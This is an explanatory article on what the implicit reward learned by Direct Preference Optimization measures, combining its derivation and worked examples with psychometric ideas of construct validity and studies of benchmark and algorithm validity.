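# What the implicit reward learned by direct preference methods measures

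## What an implicit reward is and how it is computed

A language model first learns to write by predicting text, but much of what it could write is unhelpful or wrong, so developers usually train it further on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for this step, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in a 2023 paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has both a DPO-trained model and the version it started from can compute a score, called the implicit reward, for any response to any prompt. Researchers use this score to rank responses, choose training data and supervise further training, much as they would use the output of a model built for scoring.

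### Preference pairs and hidden scores

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two responses from a large language model and a label showing which one a human preferred.

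Such a label does not record how much better the chosen response was or in what respect, and it usually does not show how many people would agree. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of datasets either rely on a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict.

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

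P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the hidden score can be read as an Elo rating. As with chess ratings, the zero point is arbitrary, so adding 100 to the scores of both responses doesn't change any predicted preference.

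### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a separate model that estimates these scores. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard construction. A language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a long list of numbers, its hidden representation of the text. One extra layer, the linear head, combines those numbers into a single score r. For each preference pair the training loss is

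loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen response is well ahead and large when the rejected one is. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives a careful reading of the result: for a given prompt, a higher score implies that the raters who generated the preference data would be more likely to prefer that response. The reading ties the score to one group of raters, and it covers comparisons within a prompt only.

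In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train an explicit reward model. They then use reinforcement learning to push a language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF takes a lot of computing resources and is hard to tune. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

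### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

DPO uses two language models. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. Each assigns a probability to any response to a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the text before it. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A log probability of −100, which is a probability of about 4 in 10^44, is ordinary for a paragraph of text.

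Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is

reward(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) = β × (log π(y) − log ref(y))

The ratio π(y) / ref(y) is the factor by which training has multiplied the response's probability. Its logarithm is positive if the response has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and zero if its probability is unchanged. Beta (β), a positive number that the developer sets before training, scales the reward. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. They derived the formula by finding the best policy under RLHF's drift penalty and rearranging the result, leaving out a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

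The DPO loss is the loss of the explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of r:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected)))

The expression inside the outer brackets is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, called the reward margin. The logistic function converts the margin into a predicted probability that a rater picks the chosen response. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is larger when the probability is lower. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

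An update on a single pair raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. The size of the update depends on a weight, σ(reward(rejected) − reward(chosen)), which is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher reward than the chosen one and close to 0 when it has a much lower reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

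The reward formula uses only two probabilities, so every language model defines an implicit reward model, as Razin and colleagues put it. The formula therefore returns a number even for text that looks nothing like the preference pairs, and you can't tell from the number alone whether the text resembles them.

### A worked example

Take beta as 0.1 and one preference pair, with these log probabilities before and after training:

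| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference model | −100 | −80 |
| Log probability under the policy | −110 | −100 |
| Change | −10 | −20 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −1 | −2 |

Both responses have become less likely, but the rejected one has dropped more. The reward margin is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the implicit reward correctly ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Given this margin, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of raters would pick the chosen response. The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Every pair starts at 0.69 because the policy and reference model are identical at first, which makes the margin zero.

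The policy nonetheless gives the rejected response the higher probability. Its log probability is 10 higher than that of the chosen response, which makes it about 22,000 times more likely. Under the reference model, it was about 485 million times more likely. Training therefore halved the difference in log probability from 20 to 10, and the reward margin measures that reduction.

Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. On a dataset containing only this pair, reward accuracy would be 100% and ranking accuracy 0%. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. That is a good reason if the question is how the model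 will write, but reward accuracy is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the model as a scorer.

Chen and colleagues rearrange the margin into a policy part minus a reference part, which in this example gives 0.1 × (−10 − (−20)) = 1. The policy still favours the rejected response by 10 points. To favour the chosen response, it would have to make up all of the reference model's 20-point deficit, which would put the margin above 2 and the loss below 0.13.

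Longer training may not bring that about. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *KTO* that when raters disagree about a pair, the ideal DPO policy can give more probability to the response the minority prefers, even while the implicit reward ranks the majority's choice higher. In the example above, if 73% of raters favour the chosen response, the ideal policy leaves the 10-point gap in place. It favours the chosen response only if more than 88% of raters do. DPO can therefore work as intended and still produce a correct reward ranking with a wrong probability ranking.

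The example also shows that, on a single pair, the loss constrains the difference between the two rewards but not their level. If the policy had ended with log probabilities of −90 and −80, the rewards would have been 1 and 0. The margin and the loss would have been the same, even though the chosen response would have become more likely than at the start instead of less likely.

Training software routinely reports these quantities. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular open-source training library, lists the average chosen reward, average rejected reward, accuracy and margin among the figures logged during DPO. Small differences in definition matter when comparing logs. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher, while Razin and colleagues give half credit for a tie. Before the first update, every reward is zero and every pair is a tie, so the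 same policy has an accuracy of 0% under TRL's rule and 50% under theirs.

The scale of reported margins can also differ between tools. The DPO guide from the AI company Thinking Machines defines the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards. In the guide's sample output, the average rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the reported margin is 0.0021. A second multiplication by a beta of 0.1 would explain the factor of ten. The reported loss of 0.684 fits the larger figure, since an average margin of 0.0021 would put the loss at 0.692 or higher. It is safer to recompute margins from the log probabilities before comparing them between tools.

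### The rewards that other methods imply

Several later methods also train directly on preference data, and each implies its own reward. Some divide by the length of the response, so we assume the chosen response has 110 tokens and the rejected one has 80. The policy's average log probability per token is then −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.25 for the rejected one. The last column of the table applies each formula to this same policy, although each method would actually have trained a different one.

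| Method | Implied reward of response y | Uses a reference model | Chosen and rejected reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) | Yes | −1 and −2 (β = 0.1) |
| IPO | log(π(y) / ref(y)) | Yes | −10 and −20 |
| KTO | log(π(y) / ref(y)) | Yes | −10 and −20 |
| SimPO | β × log π(y) / length of y | No | −2 and −2.5 (β = 2) |
| ORPO | log(p / (1 − p)), with p = exp(log π(y) / length of y) | No | −0.54 and −0.91 |

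Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption. Under that assumption, a response that all raters prefer must score infinitely higher than the alternative, and a pair with a single label looks the same as a unanimous one. DPO's loss therefore rewards widening the margin without limit. IPO instead pulls the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of beta. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would reduce the difference of 10 in the example. IPO's score also measures a win probability, whereas DPO's is closer to an Elo rating. For an ideal IPO policy, differences in the log ratio are proportional to differences in how often raters prefer each response to one drawn at random from the model that supplied the data.

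KTO learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. It compares each log ratio with a baseline, the policy's average drift from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues place beta in the function that converts a reward into a human value, rather than in the reward, so KTO and DPO rewards are on different scales even when the two policies are identical.

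The two remaining methods drop the reference model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) use the average log probability per token as the reward because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. Their loss also requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a set amount. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) convert the same average into odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. They add a comparison of the two responses' odds to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, because in an experiment, supervised training alone also raised the log probabilities of the rejected responses.

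All five formulas rank the example pair correctly, but the SimPO and ORPO rankings depend on the responses' lengths. If the lengths were swapped, so that the chosen response had 80 tokens and the rejected one 110, the SimPO rewards would be −2.75 and −1.82, and both SimPO and ORPO would rank the rejected response higher. The DPO, IPO and KTO rewards would not change. Under SimPO and ORPO, a higher reward always means a higher average probability per token, so only the methods that use a reference model can rank responses differently from per-token likelihood.

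### Candidates for what the score measures

On the most ambitious reading, the implicit reward measures the strength of human preference. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reaches its ideal end point, a margin of 1 means that 73% of raters would pick the chosen response, and a margin of 2 means that 88% would. On this reading, the margin should also track how raters split on pairs outside the training data.

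A more modest reading is that the implicit reward measures fit to one dataset's labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that comparison data need not come from hidden scores and that some labels come from AI systems. It proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest match, within the Bradley–Terry family, to the preferences in the dataset, whatever process produced them. Such a score could predict new labels from the same source well but labels from another source badly.

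A third candidate for what the implicit reward measures is change from the reference model. In one sense this is simply true, because the formula contains nothing else. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the log ratio as the drop in a response's surprisal, or negative log probability, from the reference model to the policy. The chosen response in the example has a reward of −1 because the policy gives it 22,000 times less probability than the reference model did, whatever raters thought of it. It is still unclear how much of the change reflects quality and how much is a side effect of updates on other text.

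The score may also depend on surface features of text, such as particular words, phrasing or length. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more than explicit ones on superficial token-level cues. Two responses with the same meaning could therefore receive quite different rewards.

More than one of these readings can be true at once, and ordinary preference data can make them hard to tell apart. For instance, Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. A score that tracked only length would beat chance on such data, and it would look like a measure of preference until someone varied length and quality separately.

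## How psychologists test whether a score measures what it claims

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists write questions and turn the answers into a score. They then have to show that the score reflects the intended quality, called the construct, and not something that tends to accompany it, such as a habit of giving answers that make the test-taker look good. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. The same methods apply to implicit rewards with few changes, with responses in place of test-takers and helpfulness or human preference as the construct.

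### Competing accounts of validity

An employer who tests applicants can later compare their scores with how well those hired do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers cases where no such standard is fully trustworthy. In one example, a researcher checks a test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If the test gives that patient a low score, either the test or the psychiatrist may be wrong. Preference labels can also be wrong. When a hurried rater picks the longer of two answers and the implicit reward is higher for the shorter one, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

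Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was to place the construct in a theory, which they called a nomological network. This is a set of laws linking the construct to other constructs and to observable things. The theory yields predictions, including that certain correlations will be close to zero. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anxiety would explain that, but so would academic ambition. If the scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, ambition becomes a less plausible explanation. For an implicit reward, the theory would have to specify whose preferences the reward reflects and on what kinds of prompt. It would also have to predict how the reward changes when someone corrects an error in a response or pads it with empty sentences.

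Validation should estimate how well a test measures the intended trait rather than declare the test valid or invalid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher has defined as irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at most 84% of the test's reliable variance can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, the tentative lower bound is 36%. Cronbach and Meehl add that mathematical analysis of the scoring rule can provide evidence against a test's validity. Several studies had scored "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's questionnaire answers, until a mathematical argument showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general. An implicit reward can be analyzed the same way because its scoring rule is a short formula.

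In a rival account, *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Both conditions are hard for an implicit reward to meet. If some raters value brevity and others value detail, there may be no single "human preference" for the reward to measure. Even if there is, it can affect the reward only through the raters' labels and the training updates, and the policy may learn a by-product instead, such as a preference for length.

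On this account, changing the attribute while holding everything else fixed gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. Cronbach and Meehl also valued such interventions. They are easier to carry out on responses than on people, because a researcher can rewrite a response in a minute but can't easily make a person less anxious.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick criticised the traditional division of validity into separate types because it left out the consequences of acting on a score. On this view, an implicit reward good enough for discarding the worst tenth of a dataset could still be unfit for supervising further training, because training pushes a policy towards whatever responses score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Evidence that the reward is fit for training would have to include the behaviour of the resulting model.

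### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They required convergent validity, meaning agreement between different measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning a measure's independence from traits it is not meant to capture. They assumed that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. For example, Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, far more than the two qualities plausibly could, because the raters' general impression of each teacher had influenced both ratings. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods.

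Suppose, then, that researchers collect pairs of responses and obtain two sets of labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They train a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on each set. New raters then score a fresh collection of responses on both traits, so every response has six scores. The DPO formula omits a term that differs between prompts, so the researchers subtract each prompt's average from the scores before computing correlations. All the numbers in this matrix are invented:

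| | Implicit, helpful | Implicit, harmless | Explicit, helpful | Explicit, harmless | Human, helpful | Human, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, helpfulness | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Implicit reward, harmlessness | 0.55 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Explicit reward model, helpfulness | **0.50** | 0.30 | (0.90) | | | |
| Explicit reward model, harmlessness | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
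| Human rating, helpfulness | **0.30** | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.10 | (0.60) | |
| Human rating, harmlessness | 0.15 | **0.25** | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.15 | (0.60) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and the bold figures are correlations between different measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske want each bold figure to be well above zero and to exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. All six meet both conditions. For example, the implicit reward and the human rating for helpfulness correlate 0.30, while the correlations between these two methods across different traits are only 0.15 and 0.20.

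A harder requirement is that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than one method's scores for two different traits. The explicit reward models meet it, since their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.35 and all of their bold figures are higher. The implicit rewards fail it because their scores for the two traits correlate at 0.55, which is higher than any correlation between an implicit reward and another measure of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of relationships between traits in every part of the matrix, but with only two traits there is little to compare beyond the sign of the correlation, which is positive throughout.

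Human raters in this example see little connection between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the correlation between the two implicit reward scores must come from the measurement method. The cause could be response length or the starting model that both policies share. A researcher who had studied only helpfulness would have seen correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 and might have reported that the measure was moderately valid.

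Failures like this were common in psychology. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data in which schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Peer ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but peer ratings of a trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. In most of the studies they reviewed, methods accounted for more of the variance than traits did. They therefore asked for some convergence between distinct methods rather than complete agreement.

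### Unreliable scores and narrow samples

Low correlations can have duller causes than a lack of validity. One is random error. If raters give the same response different scores on different days, nothing can correlate highly with their ratings. The usual correction for this attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

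corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

In the matrix, the implicit reward for helpfulness has a reliability of 0.8, the human rating has a reliability of 0.6, and the two correlate at 0.30. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.43. The denominator, about 0.69, is the highest correlation one would expect to observe, even if the two measures differed only through independent random errors. The implicit rewards still fail after correction, because the correlation between their two traits also rises, from 0.55 to 0.69.

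If the claim concerns DPO as a way of measuring preference, the relevant reliability is the agreement between policies trained on the same pairs with different random seeds. Scoring a response twice with the same policy and reference model gives the same number, apart from small computational differences, so an implicit reward can look perfectly reliable even though a policy trained with another seed may score the response differently.

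A score can be reliable without measuring what it claims to measure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 language models answer questions about their own behaviour and compared the answers with human ratings of what the models wrote. The questionnaire had an internal consistency of at least 0.93 on each of its five scales, yet its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. The correlation reached 0.40 only on verbosity. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of just 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71. The corrected figure is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval around the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70 and the correction magnifies that uncertainty along with the estimate.

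Another cause of low correlations is range restriction, or too little variation in the sample. Suppose an implicit reward correlates 0.60 with human ratings over a broad mix of good and bad responses. If a researcher keeps only responses whose human ratings have half the original spread, the standard formula for a straight-line relationship gives an expected correlation of 0.35, although neither the reward nor the raters have changed. Campbell and Fiske saw this in a study of trainee psychologists, whose self-ratings bunched towards the favourable end of the scale. They gave this as one reason why self-ratings agreed less well with other people's ratings.

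A sample of responses from one capable model is often narrow in this way, especially after someone has filtered out the poor ones. Reliability also falls, because the real differences shrink while the random error stays the same size. A test set that pairs excellent answers with obviously bad ones has the opposite effect and can make a mediocre score look accurate. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless we know how varied the responses were in each.

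### Comparisons between scores that share parts

Agreement between two measures is more informative the more easily they could have disagreed. Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree. They count agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. Most of the measures available for checking an implicit reward fall between these extremes.

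The policy's own log probability is the clearest case, because the implicit reward is calculated from the difference between it and the reference model's log probability. If the two log probabilities have the same variance across responses and correlate with each other at ρ, the reward's correlation with the policy's log probability is √((1 − ρ) / 2). This gives 0.71 when the two are uncorrelated, even if neither carries any information about preference. A trained policy usually stays close to its reference model, which raises ρ and lowers the reward's correlation with the policy's log probability. At ρ = 0.9, that correlation is 0.22.

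The correlation also depends on how much the two quantities vary. With ρ still at 0.9, it would be 0.57 if the policy's log probabilities varied 20% more than the reference model's, and −0.22 if they varied 20% less. Both the size and the sign of such a correlation are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the arithmetic alone would produce. One useful control would be a policy trained on the same pairs with randomly swapped labels, which would keep the formula and most of the training procedure but remove the preferences.

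The overlap between explicit reward models and implicit rewards is harder to see. Controlled comparisons such as the one by Razin and colleagues train both on the same preference pairs and from the same language model. This is the right design for finding out how the two ways of computing a reward differ, but it is weaker for validation because both scorers can learn the same labelling errors and inherit the same blind spots. Held-out preference labels have a similar limitation if they come from the raters who labelled the training data. If those raters favoured long answers, both sets of labels would reflect that preference, and a reward that had learned it would seem more accurate as a result.

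Correction for attenuation makes this problem worse because it assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. Contreras's study suggests how misleading shared errors could be. On a responsiveness scale, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference is suggestive at best, with 25 models and a p-value of 0.04, but a researcher who had used only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

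Comparing two methods that share parts can still be informative. Campbell and Fiske observed that when methods overlap, all the correlations between them tend to rise, so a researcher can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the others. In the invented matrix, the implicit and explicit rewards correlate 0.50 for helpfulness, compared with 0.30 when the traits are mismatched. This gap is better evidence of validity than the 0.50 alone.

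### Validity tests of AI benchmarks and algorithms

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best and middling models scored almost the same (restricted range) and four whose results depended heavily on answer formatting. For the remaining 48, they calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

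Safety benchmarks often failed to converge, with correlations frequently near or below zero among benchmarks for refusal, for detecting unsafe content and for bias. Capability benchmarks converged but did not discriminate, as reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, a shared scoring format mattered more than a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues reduced scoring format to two categories, graded by an AI judge or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

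They also found that BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, may measure the wrong thing. It includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, after a passage that mentions only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading. The correlation between model rankings by BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was, on average, 0.15 higher than the correlation with other bias benchmarks. However, the benchmarks did not vary format and concept systematically, as a full matrix would, and the analysis did not remove the general ability that helps a model on almost every benchmark. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may also mean that "bias" covers several different things.

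*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis made public in February 2026, examines general ability. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. He used factor analysis, which identifies a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. This factor was also correlated with the number of parameters in each model, and Kearns argues that it largely stands in for size, which is a reason not to call it intelligence.

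Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence scores along an S-shaped curve. The largest factor fell to 41%. However, a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same result, so the curve seems to account for most of the drop. The new model predicted scores on held-out subtasks with an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The warning about dominant factors is better supported than the proposed solution. If several reward scores load on one factor, that factor might reflect length rather than quality.

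Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for discriminant validity. An algorithm passes if it predicts its intended outcome significantly better than an outcome it should not predict. The test first recalibrates the algorithm's scores for each outcome separately, then compares the prediction errors person by person. Failure is inconclusive because the algorithm may lack discriminant validity, or there may be too little data to show it.

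Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. It passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. A version trained to conceal race also failed. In a second case, COMPAS, a score that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, did not predict re-arrest significantly better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25.

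Comparing errors can mislead because some outcomes are easier to predict than others without any information. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. Forecasting a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives a log loss of only 0.07 on each white student, while forecasting a 50% chance of above-median grades gives a loss of 0.69 on every student. Recalibration does not remove this advantage. The concern about the original model still holds, because it ranked a random white student above a random non-white student 89% of the time, but ranked a random student with above-median grades above one with below-median grades only 63% of the time, even though it was built to predict grades. The evidence that the version trained to conceal race failed is less convincing, because its scores correlated 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the intended outcomes.

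Preference pairs avoid this problem. A researcher could test whether the reward margin predicts the rater's choice better than it predicts which response is longer. Putting the two responses in random order makes both outcomes fifty-fifty, so neither is easier to guess. The result would then depend mainly on the pairs in which the rater chose the shorter response, so the dataset would need enough of them to give the test statistical power.

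## What the mathematics of DPO guarantees about the reward

The formula for the implicit reward, β × log(π(y) / ref(y)), follows from a few lines of algebra. Some of its properties hold for every language model, while others hold only after ideal training on ideal data.

### From the RLHF objective to the reward

RLHF looks for a policy that scores well without drifting far from the reference model. For a single prompt, it maximises

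J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π, ref)

where r is a reward function and the average runs over responses sampled from the policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = average of [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ref(y))]

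Now take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(y) / β), and rescale:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

Substituting this into J cancels the reference probabilities:

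J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference, so Rafailov and colleagues could write the predicted preference in terms of the two models' probabilities and fit the policy directly to the labels.

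### Comparisons within and between prompts

The implicit reward is the true reward minus β × log Z, even after perfect training. Take two prompts with two possible responses each, a beta of 1, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of 50%:

| | True reward | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better response | 12 | 73% | 0.38 |
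| Prompt A, worse response | 11 | 27% | −0.62 |
| Prompt B, better response | 2 | 73% | 0.38 |
| Prompt B, worse response | 1 | 27% | −0.62 |

Within each prompt, the implicit reward reproduces the true difference of 1. It can misrank responses to different prompts, and here it scores the response worth 2 above the response worth 11. This happens because it omits a constant for each prompt, which is 11.62 for prompt A and 1.62 for prompt B.

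Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. More comparisons would not determine that shift. Explicit reward models trained on the same pairs have this limitation too, since their loss also uses only reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

A response has an implicit reward of zero when the policy and the reference model give it the same probability, regardless of its quality. Because probabilities add up to 1, responses to a prompt cannot all have positive rewards. The average reward of responses sampled from the policy is β × KL(π, ref), which is never negative. A policy's own responses therefore have a positive average reward even if training has made them worse. Keeping the highest-scoring responses from a mixed set of prompts may partly select for the prompts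 on which training changed the policy most.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. Computing an implicit reward requires the beta from training. Using 0.2 for a model trained with 0.1 keeps all rankings the same but doubles the margins, which turns a predicted 73% preference into 88%.

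### Every policy is optimal for its own reward

The derivation started with a reward and found the best policy, but it also works in reverse. For any policy π, however it was produced, we can define a reward r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y)). Multiplying ref(y) by exp(r(y) / β) then gives π(y), with Z equal to 1. Any policy is therefore the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response the policy can produce.

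If a developer fine-tunes a model to write like a pirate, its implicit reward is high for pirate talk, and no policy does better on the RLHF objective with that reward. A policy trained on randomly swapped preference labels is also optimal for its own implicit reward. The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is true of both models, so it can't be evidence that the reward reflects what people prefer. The implicit reward always describes exactly how the policy differs from the reference model, but only the training data can make that difference reflect preference.

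If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent any set of probabilities, and training on unlimited data reaches the lowest possible loss, then the implicit margin on every compared pair equals the true difference in reward. If two responses were never compared directly, the data determine their margin only when a chain of comparisons links them. Many datasets contain one pair per prompt, so they determine only one margin for each prompt, and the rewards of all other responses depend on how the model generalises.

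### The closest reward the policy can express

Real policies cannot represent every probability distribution over texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens, but a model has only billions of parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO learns when the policy cannot express the true reward.

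They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the expressible reward that minimises

sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true preference, predicted preference)

Here the KL divergence measures the mismatch between two win probabilities, such as a true 73% and a predicted 60%. If some expressible reward matches the true one, the mismatch is zero for every pair, and how often raters compared each pair doesn't matter. Otherwise DPO fits the pairs that raters compared most often at the expense of the rest. Statisticians call this a projection of the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards.

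Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons and response 3 in 88%, while response 1 beats response 3 in 73%. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third.

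Measured relative to response 3, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Response 3 always ends up in the middle, and the correct order of 2, 1, 3 is out of reach. Suppose raters compare responses 1 and 3 far more often than the other pairs. The policy can fit those comparisons only with a positive θ, which pushes the best response to the bottom. The table shows the rewards that minimise the weighted mismatch:

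| Response | True reward | Learned reward, pair 1–3 compared ten times as often | Learned reward, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the uneven case, the learned reward reverses the top two responses and also ranks the worst response above the best. With a beta of 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 21%, and the policy's average true reward drops from 2 to 1.90. This happens even though the labels are clean and unlimited and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. A larger beta would shrink the change in the policy but would not change the learned rewards. The reversal begins when raters compare responses 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

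When the counts are equal, the reward ranks the best response first but still ranks response 3 above response 1. No choice of counts can correct both errors.

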